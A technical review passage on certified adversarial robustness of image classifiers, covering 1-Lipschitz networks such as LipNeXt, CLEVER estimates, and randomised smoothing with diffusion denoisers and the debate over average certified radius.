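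The transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 properties unresolved at a perturbation size of only 1/255. Transformers multiply internal values together and use other nonlinear functions that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The designers had also removed the cases that simple bounds or attacks could settle. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but it gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition, and no other tool has confirmed the extra proofs.

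Networks trained for certification can also be difficult to verify. The competition included 60 properties of six such networks, chosen to cover a range of difficulty, and α,β-CROWN settled 38. Ladner and colleagues describe complete verification as a major computational bottleneck for certified training. For their comparison at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying the MTL-IBP networks. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours without changing which networks performed best. They therefore recommend training networks that are quick to verify over spending ever more time on the last few images.

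## Limiting how fast the network's output can change

Branch and bound can take many minutes per image because it analyses the network separately around every input. If the network's scores can only change slowly everywhere, this analysis is unnecessary because the scores give a certified radius for each input. Computing them takes one ordinary pass through the network.

### The Lipschitz certificate

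The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If a network's scores F have Lipschitz constant L in the l2 norm, then for every input x and perturbation δ

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂

Let y be the class with the highest score and j any other class, and suppose the perturbation changes their scores by a and b. The gap between the two scores changes by a − b, and

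|a − b| ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²) ≤ √2 · L‖δ‖₂

The factor √2 is necessary because one score may fall by as much as the other rises. The gap to the runner-up therefore stays positive, and the prediction stays the same, as long as

‖δ‖₂ < (top score − second score) / (√2 · L)

For a 1-Lipschitz network (one with L at most 1) and a gap of 0.40, the radius is 0.40/1.414, or 0.283. Papers on these networks usually report certified accuracy at l2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which are about 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. This prediction is just barely certified at 72/255 and would need a gap of 0.60 to be certified at 108/255.

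A large gap does not guarantee robustness if the network's Lipschitz constant is unknown. Brau and colleagues plot the gap around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. In an ordinary ResNet-56, the gap is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the gap is only 0.34, but the certified radius is about 0.24.

### Why layer norms multiply into a useless bound

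The largest singular value of a linear layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a change in its input. ReLUs never magnify a change, so the product of the layers' largest singular values is an upper bound on L. In ordinary networks this bound is usually far too large, because a network reaches it only if every layer stretches the perturbation as much as it can.

Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a largest singular value of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4. But together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. After ten such pairs the true constant is still 1, but the bound is about a million. A gap of 10 would then certify a radius of only 0.000007.

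Dividing each layer by its largest singular value lowers the bound to 1, but each pair then shrinks every input to a quarter of its length. After ten pairs, the scores hardly depend on the input, so the gaps are tiny and the gradients are too small to train with. To avoid this, *LipSSD* (2026), which builds 1-Lipschitz object detectors, keeps all the singular values close to 1.

The singular values of an orthogonal matrix are all 1, so it preserves the length of every vector. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the Lipschitz bound of 1 is exact for a stack of orthogonal linear layers. The ReLU activation is 1-Lipschitz too, but it erases differences between negative values. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead use MinMax, which sorts values in pairs and therefore preserves the vector's length.

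### Penalties, re-parameterisation and updates on the orthogonal set

The simplest way to get near-orthogonal layers is to add a penalty to the training loss:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix, the norm is the root of the sum of squared entries, and β sets the strength. Cisse and colleagues used it in 2017. With a suitable step size, gradient descent on this penalty alone coincides with a classical algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal. A singular value of 0.5 goes to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four steps. But in training the penalty competes with the classification loss, so the weights end up only near the orthogonal set, and a certificate still needs a separate bound on L.

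Re-parameterisation enforces the constraint exactly. The optimiser adjusts free parameters θ, and a fixed formula turns them into a layer that is 1-Lipschitz for any θ. In the table, A is θ − θᵀ, a skew-symmetric matrix (transposing it reverses its sign).

| Method | Weights or layer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix exponential | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | Rotation |
| Cayley transform | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | Rotation, using a matrix inverse instead of a series |
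| BRO | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, where θ has fewer columns than rows | Reflection |
| SLL | x − 2θD⁻¹ · ReLU(θᵀx + b) | A 1-Lipschitz residual layer with the ReLU built in |

In SLL, D is a diagonal matrix computed from θ that keeps the correction from being too large. With a single input, θ = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere, so this combination of a ReLU and a residual connection preserves the size of gradients, which a ReLU alone would not.

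Training has to evaluate the formula and differentiate through it in every layer on every pass. This takes more computation for convolutions, the layers that combine neighbouring pixels. Cayley and BRO layers handle convolutions by taking a Fourier transform, applying the formula separately at each spatial frequency, and transforming back. At test time a network can store the results of the formula, but it still needs the Fourier transforms.

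The third approach starts with orthogonal weights and changes the optimiser so that every update keeps them orthogonal. The network then uses ordinary matrix multiplications, and training doesn't have to differentiate through a formula that makes the weights orthogonal.

None of these methods makes the gaps large, so the training loss has to do that. One option is a hinge loss that falls to zero once the gap for the correct class reaches √2·L·ε. GloRo (2021) instead adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2·L·ε. The network then certifies a prediction at radius ε exactly when the extra class does not have the highest score, so ordinary cross-entropy can train for certified accuracy.

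### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained 1-Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters, using updates that stay within the set of orthogonal matrices. Most earlier 1-Lipschitz networks had 32 million parameters or fewer. Each block uses an orthogonal matrix R to mix the channels (the values stored at each image position), applies a spatial step, and undoes the mixing with Rᵀ. It then applies another orthogonal matrix M and a nonlinear step.

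If X is one of the orthogonal matrices and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to it, an ordinary step X − ηG would leave the orthogonal set. LipNeXt multiplies instead:

X ← X · exp(A), with A proportional to −η(XᵀG − GᵀX)

Since A is skew-symmetric, exp(A) is a rotation, so the product stays orthogonal. In practice, running averages from the standard optimiser Adam replace the raw gradient.

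Computing a matrix exponential at every step would be slow, but large networks train with small step sizes, so A is small and the first few terms of the series are enough. Let s be the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. LipNeXt stops at the A² term if s is below 0.05, at A³ if it is below 0.25 and at A⁴ if it is below 1, and otherwise computes the full exponential.

At the 0.05 threshold, stopping the series at A² can stretch a vector by about two parts in ten million. If 100,000 such errors accumulated in the same direction, they would stretch it by 2%, and the network would no longer be 1-Lipschitz. LipNeXt therefore replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass over the data. It also adapts Lookahead, which stabilises training by periodically averaging the current weights with earlier ones. An average of two rotations is generally not a rotation, so LipNeXt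 returns to the earlier matrix and applies half of the accumulated update. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the replacement step lowered certified accuracy at 72/255 from 58.8% to 57.2%, and leaving out Lookahead lowered it to 57.8%.

Orthogonal updates work on matrices, and nobody has found an equivalent for convolution kernels. LipNeXt avoids convolutions by shifting some channels one position across the image. By default, a sixteenth of the channels move in each of the four directions, and values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite one. A shift only rearranges values, so it preserves length exactly, whereas averaging neighbouring pixels would turn an alternating pattern of +1 and −1 into zeros. Removing the shifts lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%, and shifting every channel lowered it to 79.0%.

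Hu and colleagues also state a theorem that the only length-preserving convolutions of a single channel are shifts, possibly with a change of sign. Their proof assumes an equality without establishing it, and the theorem is false for kernels as large as the image. For example, on a 2 by 2 image, the kernel with entries ½, ½, ½ and −½ also preserves length. The theorem holds for kernels up to half the image's width, such as the usual 3 by 3 ones. The certificate relies only on shifts preserving length.

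The nonlinear step, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. With β = 0.5 and suitable rotations before and after, it can reproduce MinMax. The default of β = 0.75 did slightly better than MinMax, with 58.8% certified accuracy compared with 58.0%. At the end, the network computes the Euclidean length of each channel over all positions and passes the results to the classifier. This length computation is also 1-Lipschitz.

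### Results for LipNeXt and earlier networks

The CIFAR-10 table includes AOL, which rescales weights to make them nearly orthogonal, and BRONet, a 2025 network with BRO layers. The last three columns give certified accuracy at each l2 radius.

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | No | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
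| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | No | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
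| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

LipNeXt's largest gain over BRONet is in clean accuracy, where it leads by 5.5 points with synthetic data. Its certified accuracy at 72/255 is only 1.2 points higher, though it has more than seven times as many parameters. The synthetic images have a much larger effect, adding about ten points to BRONet's certified accuracy at that radius. With synthetic data, seven earlier methods all score between 65.1% and 67.4% at 72/255, and Cayley layers reach 66.9%, so the choice of formula for orthogonal layers seems to matter less than the older results suggest.

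Without synthetic data, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting.

On ImageNet they trained separate networks for two radii. LiResNet, an earlier design, estimates the Lipschitz constant of each block and penalises their product.

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean / certified at 36/255 | Clean / certified at 1 |
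|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At radius 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is eight points above LiResNet's, but the LiResNet model is about 40 times smaller. At 36/255, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of BRONet with synthetic images. LipNeXt trains much faster for its size. The one-billion-parameter version took 8.9 minutes per pass over the data on eight H100 processors, while BRONet took 10.5. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision, whereas LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit format. Brau and colleagues caution that with such low precision, the constant of 1 depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

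A further experiment used 400 of the ImageNet classes, a depth of 32 blocks and a radius of 1. Hu and colleagues widened the network, increasing the number of parameters from 64 million to one billion in four doublings. Each doubling added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, which rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Depth helped less, and going from 64 to 128 blocks at a fixed width brought no gain in certified accuracy. The gains from width show no sign of levelling off, but each small gain requires doubling the number of parameters.

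No later 1-Lipschitz classifier appears to have beaten these results. LipNeXt is the newest classifier design in Brau and colleagues' October 2026 tutorial.

### A bound and an estimate

One can try to measure L for an ordinary pretrained network instead of constraining it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed a score called CLEVER that does this around one input. It uses the gap g between the scores of the predicted class and a rival class. Within a ball around the input, the Lipschitz constant of g is the largest length its gradient reaches. Dividing the gap at the input by this constant gives a safe radius, as long as that radius is no larger than the ball's. The formula has no √2 because it uses the Lipschitz constant of the gap itself.

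Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so CLEVER samples it:

1. Draw 1,024 random points in the ball and keep the largest gradient length.
2. Repeat this 500 times.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which describes the maxima of bounded quantities, to the 500 values.
4. Take the upper end of the fitted distribution as the constant and divide the gap by it.

The CLEVER score is usually smaller than the perturbations that attacks need, as a lower bound should be. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet with random target classes, the average l2 score was 0.30, and the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average perturbation of 0.65. But on Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier, the score exceeded the size of a successful perturbation for up to 25% of the images, so those images had adversarial examples inside the radius that CLEVER indicated was safe.

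Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample adds a staircase function that rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels before it enters a vulnerable network. This hardly changes the network, but it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. CLEVER samples only zeros, so it treats the network as constant and gives it the highest possible score. CLEVER doesn't strictly apply to a staircase, which has no finite Lipschitz constant, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps. As the ramps get narrower, the true constant rises and the chance of sampling a point on a ramp falls.

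Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is a tool for designers, who know about the staircase and can ignore it when computing gradients. They tested this on an ImageNet network with coarser rounding and JPEG compression, two kinds of input processing that mask gradients. For the runner-up class, the average score fell from 0.14 without processing to 0.10 and 0.12 with it, so the masking no longer inflated the score.

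This deals with masking that the designer knows about. Goodfellow had already allowed for that case. He was concerned about causes that nobody notices, such as units whose gradients round to zero, because CLEVER doesn't detect them. The Inception-v3 result, which involved no deliberate masking, is also a problem for the score. CLEVER can help compare networks, but its scores don't count towards certified accuracy. The same caution applies to the power method, a common way of computing a layer's largest singular value. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large.

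The difference also matters when the aim is to detect attacks. A system with a valid L can refuse every input whose certified radius is below ε. If an attacker changes an image's predicted class with a perturbation no longer than ε, the original image lies within ε of the altered one and has a different prediction, so the altered image's certified radius is below ε and the system refuses it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, replaced L with a local estimate to protect an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Their detectors rejected every adversarial example tested within the budget, but the estimate was large enough for a proof in only 62% to 82% of cases. At a budget of 0.5, one detector also refused 93.6% of clean images, which fell to 32.2% when the network was adversarially trained.

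### The price of the constraint

A 1-Lipschitz network's output can't change faster than its input, and some designs can't represent every function within that limit. Plain ReLU networks with norm-limited layers, for example, can't reproduce the absolute value function without shrinking its gradient. Networks with sorting steps and residual networks with ReLUs can provably approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. According to Brau and colleagues, it is still unknown whether this holds for functions with several outputs, which is the case that matters for multi-class classification.

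Clean accuracy falls most on ImageNet. The best LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 57.0% when trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. The adversarially trained model that leads RobustBench reaches 78.8%, but it has no certificate and its training targets l-infinity perturbations. On CIFAR-10, AOL also trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy at larger radii. Among the networks without synthetic data, it has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 and the lowest clean accuracy.

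The guarantee is mostly limited to the l2 norm. The certificate has versions for other norms, but orthogonal matrices preserve only Euclidean length. For example, rotating the vector (1, 1) by 45 degrees raises its largest entry from 1 to 1.41. An l2 certificate implies an l-infinity one, but the radius is divided by the square root of the number of input values. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 72/255 shrinks to 1.3/255. On ImageNet at the usual resolution, a radius of 1 shrinks to about 0.7/255, less than one brightness level. Some networks are 1-Lipschitz in the l-infinity norm, but they need other kinds of layers. For l2, the main alternative is randomised smoothing, which works with any architecture but needs many passes through the network for each input.

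Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. It replaces each token (a vector that represents part of the input) with a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights depend on products between them. For example, if the tokens are three single numbers x, t and −t, and the weights for the first token are proportional to the exponentials of x², xt and −xt, then its new value has slope (1 + 2t²)/3 at x = 0. This slope is 1 for t = 1 and 67 for t = 10, and it grows without limit as t increases. Replacing the products with squared distances makes attention Lipschitz, but the bound grows with the number of tokens. LipsFormer, a vision transformer from 2023, replaces every component with a Lipschitz version, mainly to stabilise training. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

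## Certifying a classifier by averaging over random noise

Randomised smoothing can certify any kind of classifier, including transformers, without constraining its layers. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. A small perturbation barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change how often each answer occurs by much. Unlike a Lipschitz network's certificate, this one holds only with a stated probability.

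### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be any classifier, the base model, and let η be Gaussian noise that shifts every input value independently with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + η) = c )

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee for it. If the top class at x has a probability p above one half, g returns the same class for every perturbation whose Euclidean length is below

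R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(p) is zero at p = 0.5, 1.28 at 0.9, 2.33 at 0.99 and 3.09 at 0.999. With σ = 0.5, a top-class probability of 90% gives a radius of 0.64, and 99% gives 1.16.

The formula uses p and nothing else about the base model, which is why, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes, smoothing applies to any classifier without modification. A longer version also uses the probability q of the runner-up class:

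R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q) )

The short version follows from setting q to its worst case, 1 − p. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the longer version can certify a prediction even when p is below one half. For example, with p = 0.45, q = 0.20 and σ = 0.5, the longer version gives a radius of 0.18, while the short version cannot certify the prediction.

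### Why the radius can't be larger

For two classes, the proof fixes a perturbation δ and looks for the base model that would suffer most from it. The model must give the top class, A, a probability of p under noise around x, but is otherwise free. The perturbation moves the centre of the noise to x + δ. At any point z, the density of the moved noise divided by that of the original noise is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

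This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The most damaging model assigns A to the points with the lowest ratio, until their total probability under the noise around x is p. (The same reasoning underlies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the best statistical test between two distributions.) These are all the points on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.

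The perturbation brings the centre of the noise closer to that boundary by its own length, so the probability of A falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.5 reduces the lower bound on the top class's probability under noise to 0.61. The bound reaches one half when ‖δ‖ equals R.

The worst case is a linear classifier, for which some perturbation just longer than R changes the smoothed prediction, so no formula that uses only p can certify a larger radius. Smoothing doesn't change a linear classifier's predictions, and R is the exact distance to its boundary. A deep network's boundary is rarely flat, so its true robust radius may be larger, but proving this requires more information than the vote provides.

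A second proof connects smoothing to Lipschitz certificates. For any base model, Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability under noise has Lipschitz constant 1/σ as a function of x. A perturbation δ can therefore reduce the gap between the top two classes' Φ⁻¹ values by at most 2‖δ‖/σ, which gives the longer formula.

### Certifying by sampling

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

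1. Run the base model on 100 noisy copies of the input and pick the most frequent class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p that is too high with a probability of at most 0.1%.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius for that bound. Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new samples because a class may win the first vote partly by luck, and reusing those votes would overstate p.

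Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 votes go to the chosen class. The lower bound on p is about 0.9890, and Φ⁻¹ of that is 2.29, so the certified radius is about 1.145. Using the observed 99% instead of the lower bound would give a radius of 1.163, but without the confidence guarantee.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the lower bound is 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993, and the radius is 3.8σ, or 1.9 here. Certifying a larger radius at the same σ soon takes an impractical number of samples. A radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ requires about 24 million.

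In 2019, certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics processor. Prediction without a certified radius is much faster. With 100 samples, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. Using 10,000 samples reduced this to 1%. An attacker can make the procedure abstain with a perturbation just inside the certified radius, which can bring the vote close to a tie even though it can't change the class that g would return with unlimited samples.

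The 0.1% error rate applies to each input separately, so among 10,000 certified test images, up to ten false certificates would be unsurprising. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, which computers don't provide.

### Choosing the noise level

A larger σ increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes the images harder to classify, which lowers p. The table shows this trade-off in the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, listing the noise level that certified the most images at each radius.

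| l2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

Too much noise can also erase a class from the smoothed classifier's predictions. Suppose the input is a single number and the base model assigns class A between −1 and 1. At x = 0 and σ = 0.5, noisy copies stay in that range with probability 0.954, which gives a certified radius of 0.85. At σ = 1, the probability is 0.683 and the radius is 0.48. At σ = 2, class A loses its majority even at the centre of its region. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyses this shrinking of class regions and finds that the average certified radius rises with σ, then starts to fall somewhere between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.

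The base model has to classify noisy images well, and ordinary networks don't. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 28, many times any radius certified at that noise level, and the noisy image looks unlike anything in the ordinary training set. Cohen and colleagues therefore added noise of the same strength to the training images. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) found that smoothing at σ = 0.5 classified 56.5% of clean ImageNet images correctly with noise training and 0.4% without it.

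### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

Another way to handle the noise is to remove it before classifying. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) put a specially trained denoiser in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier. The theorem applies to the two together as the base model, so the certificate remains valid however well the denoiser works.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the special denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. Such a model generates images by removing noise in many small steps, and it is trained on a range of noise levels. At step t, a clean image x becomes √αₜ · x plus noise with variance 1 − αₜ. Carlini and colleagues pick the step at which (1 − αₜ)/αₜ equals σ², scale the noisy input by √αₜ, and have the model estimate the clean image once. Running all the remaining steps would produce sharper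 images, but the classifier was less accurate on them. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the extra steps destroy information about the original, since each adds a little new noise and fills in details by guesswork.

On ImageNet this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from a previous best of 57.0% to 71.1%, with 82.8% clean accuracy and no retraining. At a radius of 1 it reached 54.3%. An earlier method is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2 in Carlini and colleagues' own table, although they claim the best results up to a radius of 2. At 3 the earlier method is far ahead, with 23.4% compared with 13.1%. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images gave 91.2% clean accuracy and certified accuracy of 79.3% at 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues had certified 61% and 43% at those radii.

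Part of the gain comes from the classifiers, which were larger than those of earlier defences and trained on more data. But the ability to use such classifiers is an advantage over Lipschitz networks. The largest LipNeXt of Hu and colleagues certifies 22.4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1, less than half as many as this method, though it needs only one pass per image. The diffusion model and classifier take about two minutes on an A100 processor to certify one CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 samples.

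*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) still describes smoothing with diffusion denoisers as the state of the art at small radii. Other defences use diffusion models to clean up attacked images but offer no certificate.

### The dimension problem

Gaussian smoothing certifies l2 radii, so, as with Lipschitz networks, certifying an l-infinity budget of ε on an image with d colour values requires an l2 radius of at least ε√d.

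| Dataset and l-infinity budget | Colour values | l2 radius needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 3,072 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 150,528 | 6.09 |

Zhang and colleagues, in their work on detecting attacks, credit this conversion with state-of-the-art certified l-infinity robustness. That is plausible at the smallest budget. The fine-tuned CIFAR-10 classifier certifies 65.5% at a radius of 0.5, and therefore at least as much at 2/255. The best standard network trained on interval bounds has almost the same certified accuracy, 66.0%, but lower clean accuracy. The conversion does much worse at 8/255, where the interval-trained network certifies 35.5%. Dual Randomized Smoothing, the strongest method at the corresponding radius of 1.75 in Sun, Mao and Vechev's main CIFAR-10 comparison, certifies only 8.8% at that radius. On ImageNet, a radius of 6.09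 requires a σ of at least 1.6, more than one and a half times the full range of a pixel, even if all 100,000 votes agree.

Cohen and colleagues hoped that other kinds of noise would suit other norms. Two results from 2020 show that changing the noise doesn't avoid the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, consider any noise distribution that guarantees robustness in an lp norm with p above 2, whatever the base model. For 99% of the pixels, the variance of the noise must grow at least in proportion to

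d^(1 − 2/p) · ε² · (1 − s)/s²

where s is the gap between the probabilities of the top two classes. For l-infinity the exponent of d is 1, so the standard deviation grows with ε√d, as it does for Gaussian noise. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for noise drawn independently for each pixel, where Gaussian noise already has essentially the best possible dependence on d.

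Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. When a picture is enlarged fourfold in each direction, averaging each block of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ can be four times as large. But the radius needed for a fixed l-infinity budget also grows fourfold, so enlarging the picture makes certifying that budget no easier.

These theorems limit certificates that must hold for every base model. They don't show that smoothed classifiers are weak against l-infinity attacks, or rule out a better certificate that uses the structure of a particular network.

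### A noise level for each input

Using one σ for all inputs is a compromise, because some images keep their class under heavy noise while others change class under light noise. But choosing σ separately for each input can invalidate the proof. The theorem compares the votes at x and x + δ under the same σ, and an attacker might move the input to a point where the system chooses a different σ.

Some earlier methods stored a region around each test input and reused that input's noise level σ for later inputs in the region, so their answers depended on earlier inputs. Others let σ vary only slowly, because the Neyman–Pearson proof allows little more variation. Sun and colleagues start from the Lipschitz proof and show that σ can vary freely, as long as it is constant throughout the region being certified.

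They establish this with a second smoothed classifier, which predicts the best of a few noise levels for each input. It has its own fixed σ, and its certificate gives a radius within which the choice of noise level can't change. The main classifier then certifies its class at the chosen level, and the smaller of the two radii applies to the whole system. The chance of error is at most the sum of the two error rates, even if the errors are related. Giving each classifier half of the usual 0.1% error rate barely lowers the radius, from 1.145 to 1.144 in the worked example.

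The method takes about 60% more time than ordinary smoothing. The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, with 10,000 samples per image. Multiscale is an earlier method that tries several noise levels and keeps the largest one that gives a certificate.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Fixed, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
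| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The dual method beats Multiscale at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but a fixed σ of 0.5 is better still at every radius up to 1.5, even without the dual method's fine-tuning. The fixed classifier's certified accuracy drops to zero at a radius of 2 because 10,000 unanimous votes certify at most 3.2σ, or 1.6. Choosing σ for each input therefore helps someone who needs some protection at both small and large radii, but the best fixed σ is still the better choice for a single radius.

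### Cheaper certificates

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, the method of Lin and colleagues, runs the network once on the clean image instead of running it on noisy images. It replaces the network's feature layers with a linear approximation, under which Gaussian noise on the input produces roughly Gaussian class scores. The method converts the distribution of these scores into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities, and draws 100,000 samples from it. Sampling takes almost no computation, and the method uses the samples' vote in the usual confidence bound and radius formula.

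Lin and colleagues say the certificates remain formally valid, but the confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real behaviour under noise. Their derivation assumes a small noise vector, but at σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 the noise has a length of about 28. Their error theorem compares the Dirichlet distribution with the Gaussian approximation, so it doesn't cover the linearisation error either.

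Their CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5 suggest that this error is enormous:

| Method | Trained with noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | No | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 9.8 |
| Ordinary sampling | Yes | 63.4% | 41.4% | 21.8% | 9.8 |
| Sampling with better confidence bounds | Yes | 63.6% | 40.9% | 22.0% | 1.2 |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | No | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% | 0.7 |

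The first and last rows use the same kind of network, trained without noise. Ordinary sampling, which measures the smoothed classifier directly, shows that it does no better than guessing, so the 85.4% figure can't describe that classifier. It can't be a certificate for the unsmoothed network either, because ordinary classifiers often have almost no accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.5, as Carlini and colleagues note. Like CLEVER scores, these figures are estimates rather than bounds, and they should not count as certified accuracy.

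*Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) has a similar weakness. It trains a second network to predict the vote counts. For about a fifth of the test images, the predicted radius was larger than the sampled one, by roughly 30% on average.

The method in the third row of the table is a safer way to save time. It still samples the real network but uses the samples more efficiently, and is about eight times faster with almost the same certified accuracy. Taking fewer samples is also valid. With 99% of the votes at σ = 0.5, cutting the samples from 100,000 to 1,000 reduces the certified radius from 1.145 to about 0.99.

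### The dispute over average certified radius

Many papers on smoothing rank methods by average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over the test set, counting misclassified images as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should abandon it. Of the 13 papers from leading conferences that the team surveyed, seven claimed the best results based on ACR alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

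A classifier that always returns the same class has an unlimited true radius on every image of that class, so its ACR grows without limit as the number of samples rises. Sun and colleagues compare it, on two equally common classes with σ = 1, with a classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on every input:

| Samples | ACR, always the same class | ACR, correct with probability 0.9 |
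|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The useless classifier wins with 50 samples, loses narrowly with 100, and wins again with 200 and with any larger number.

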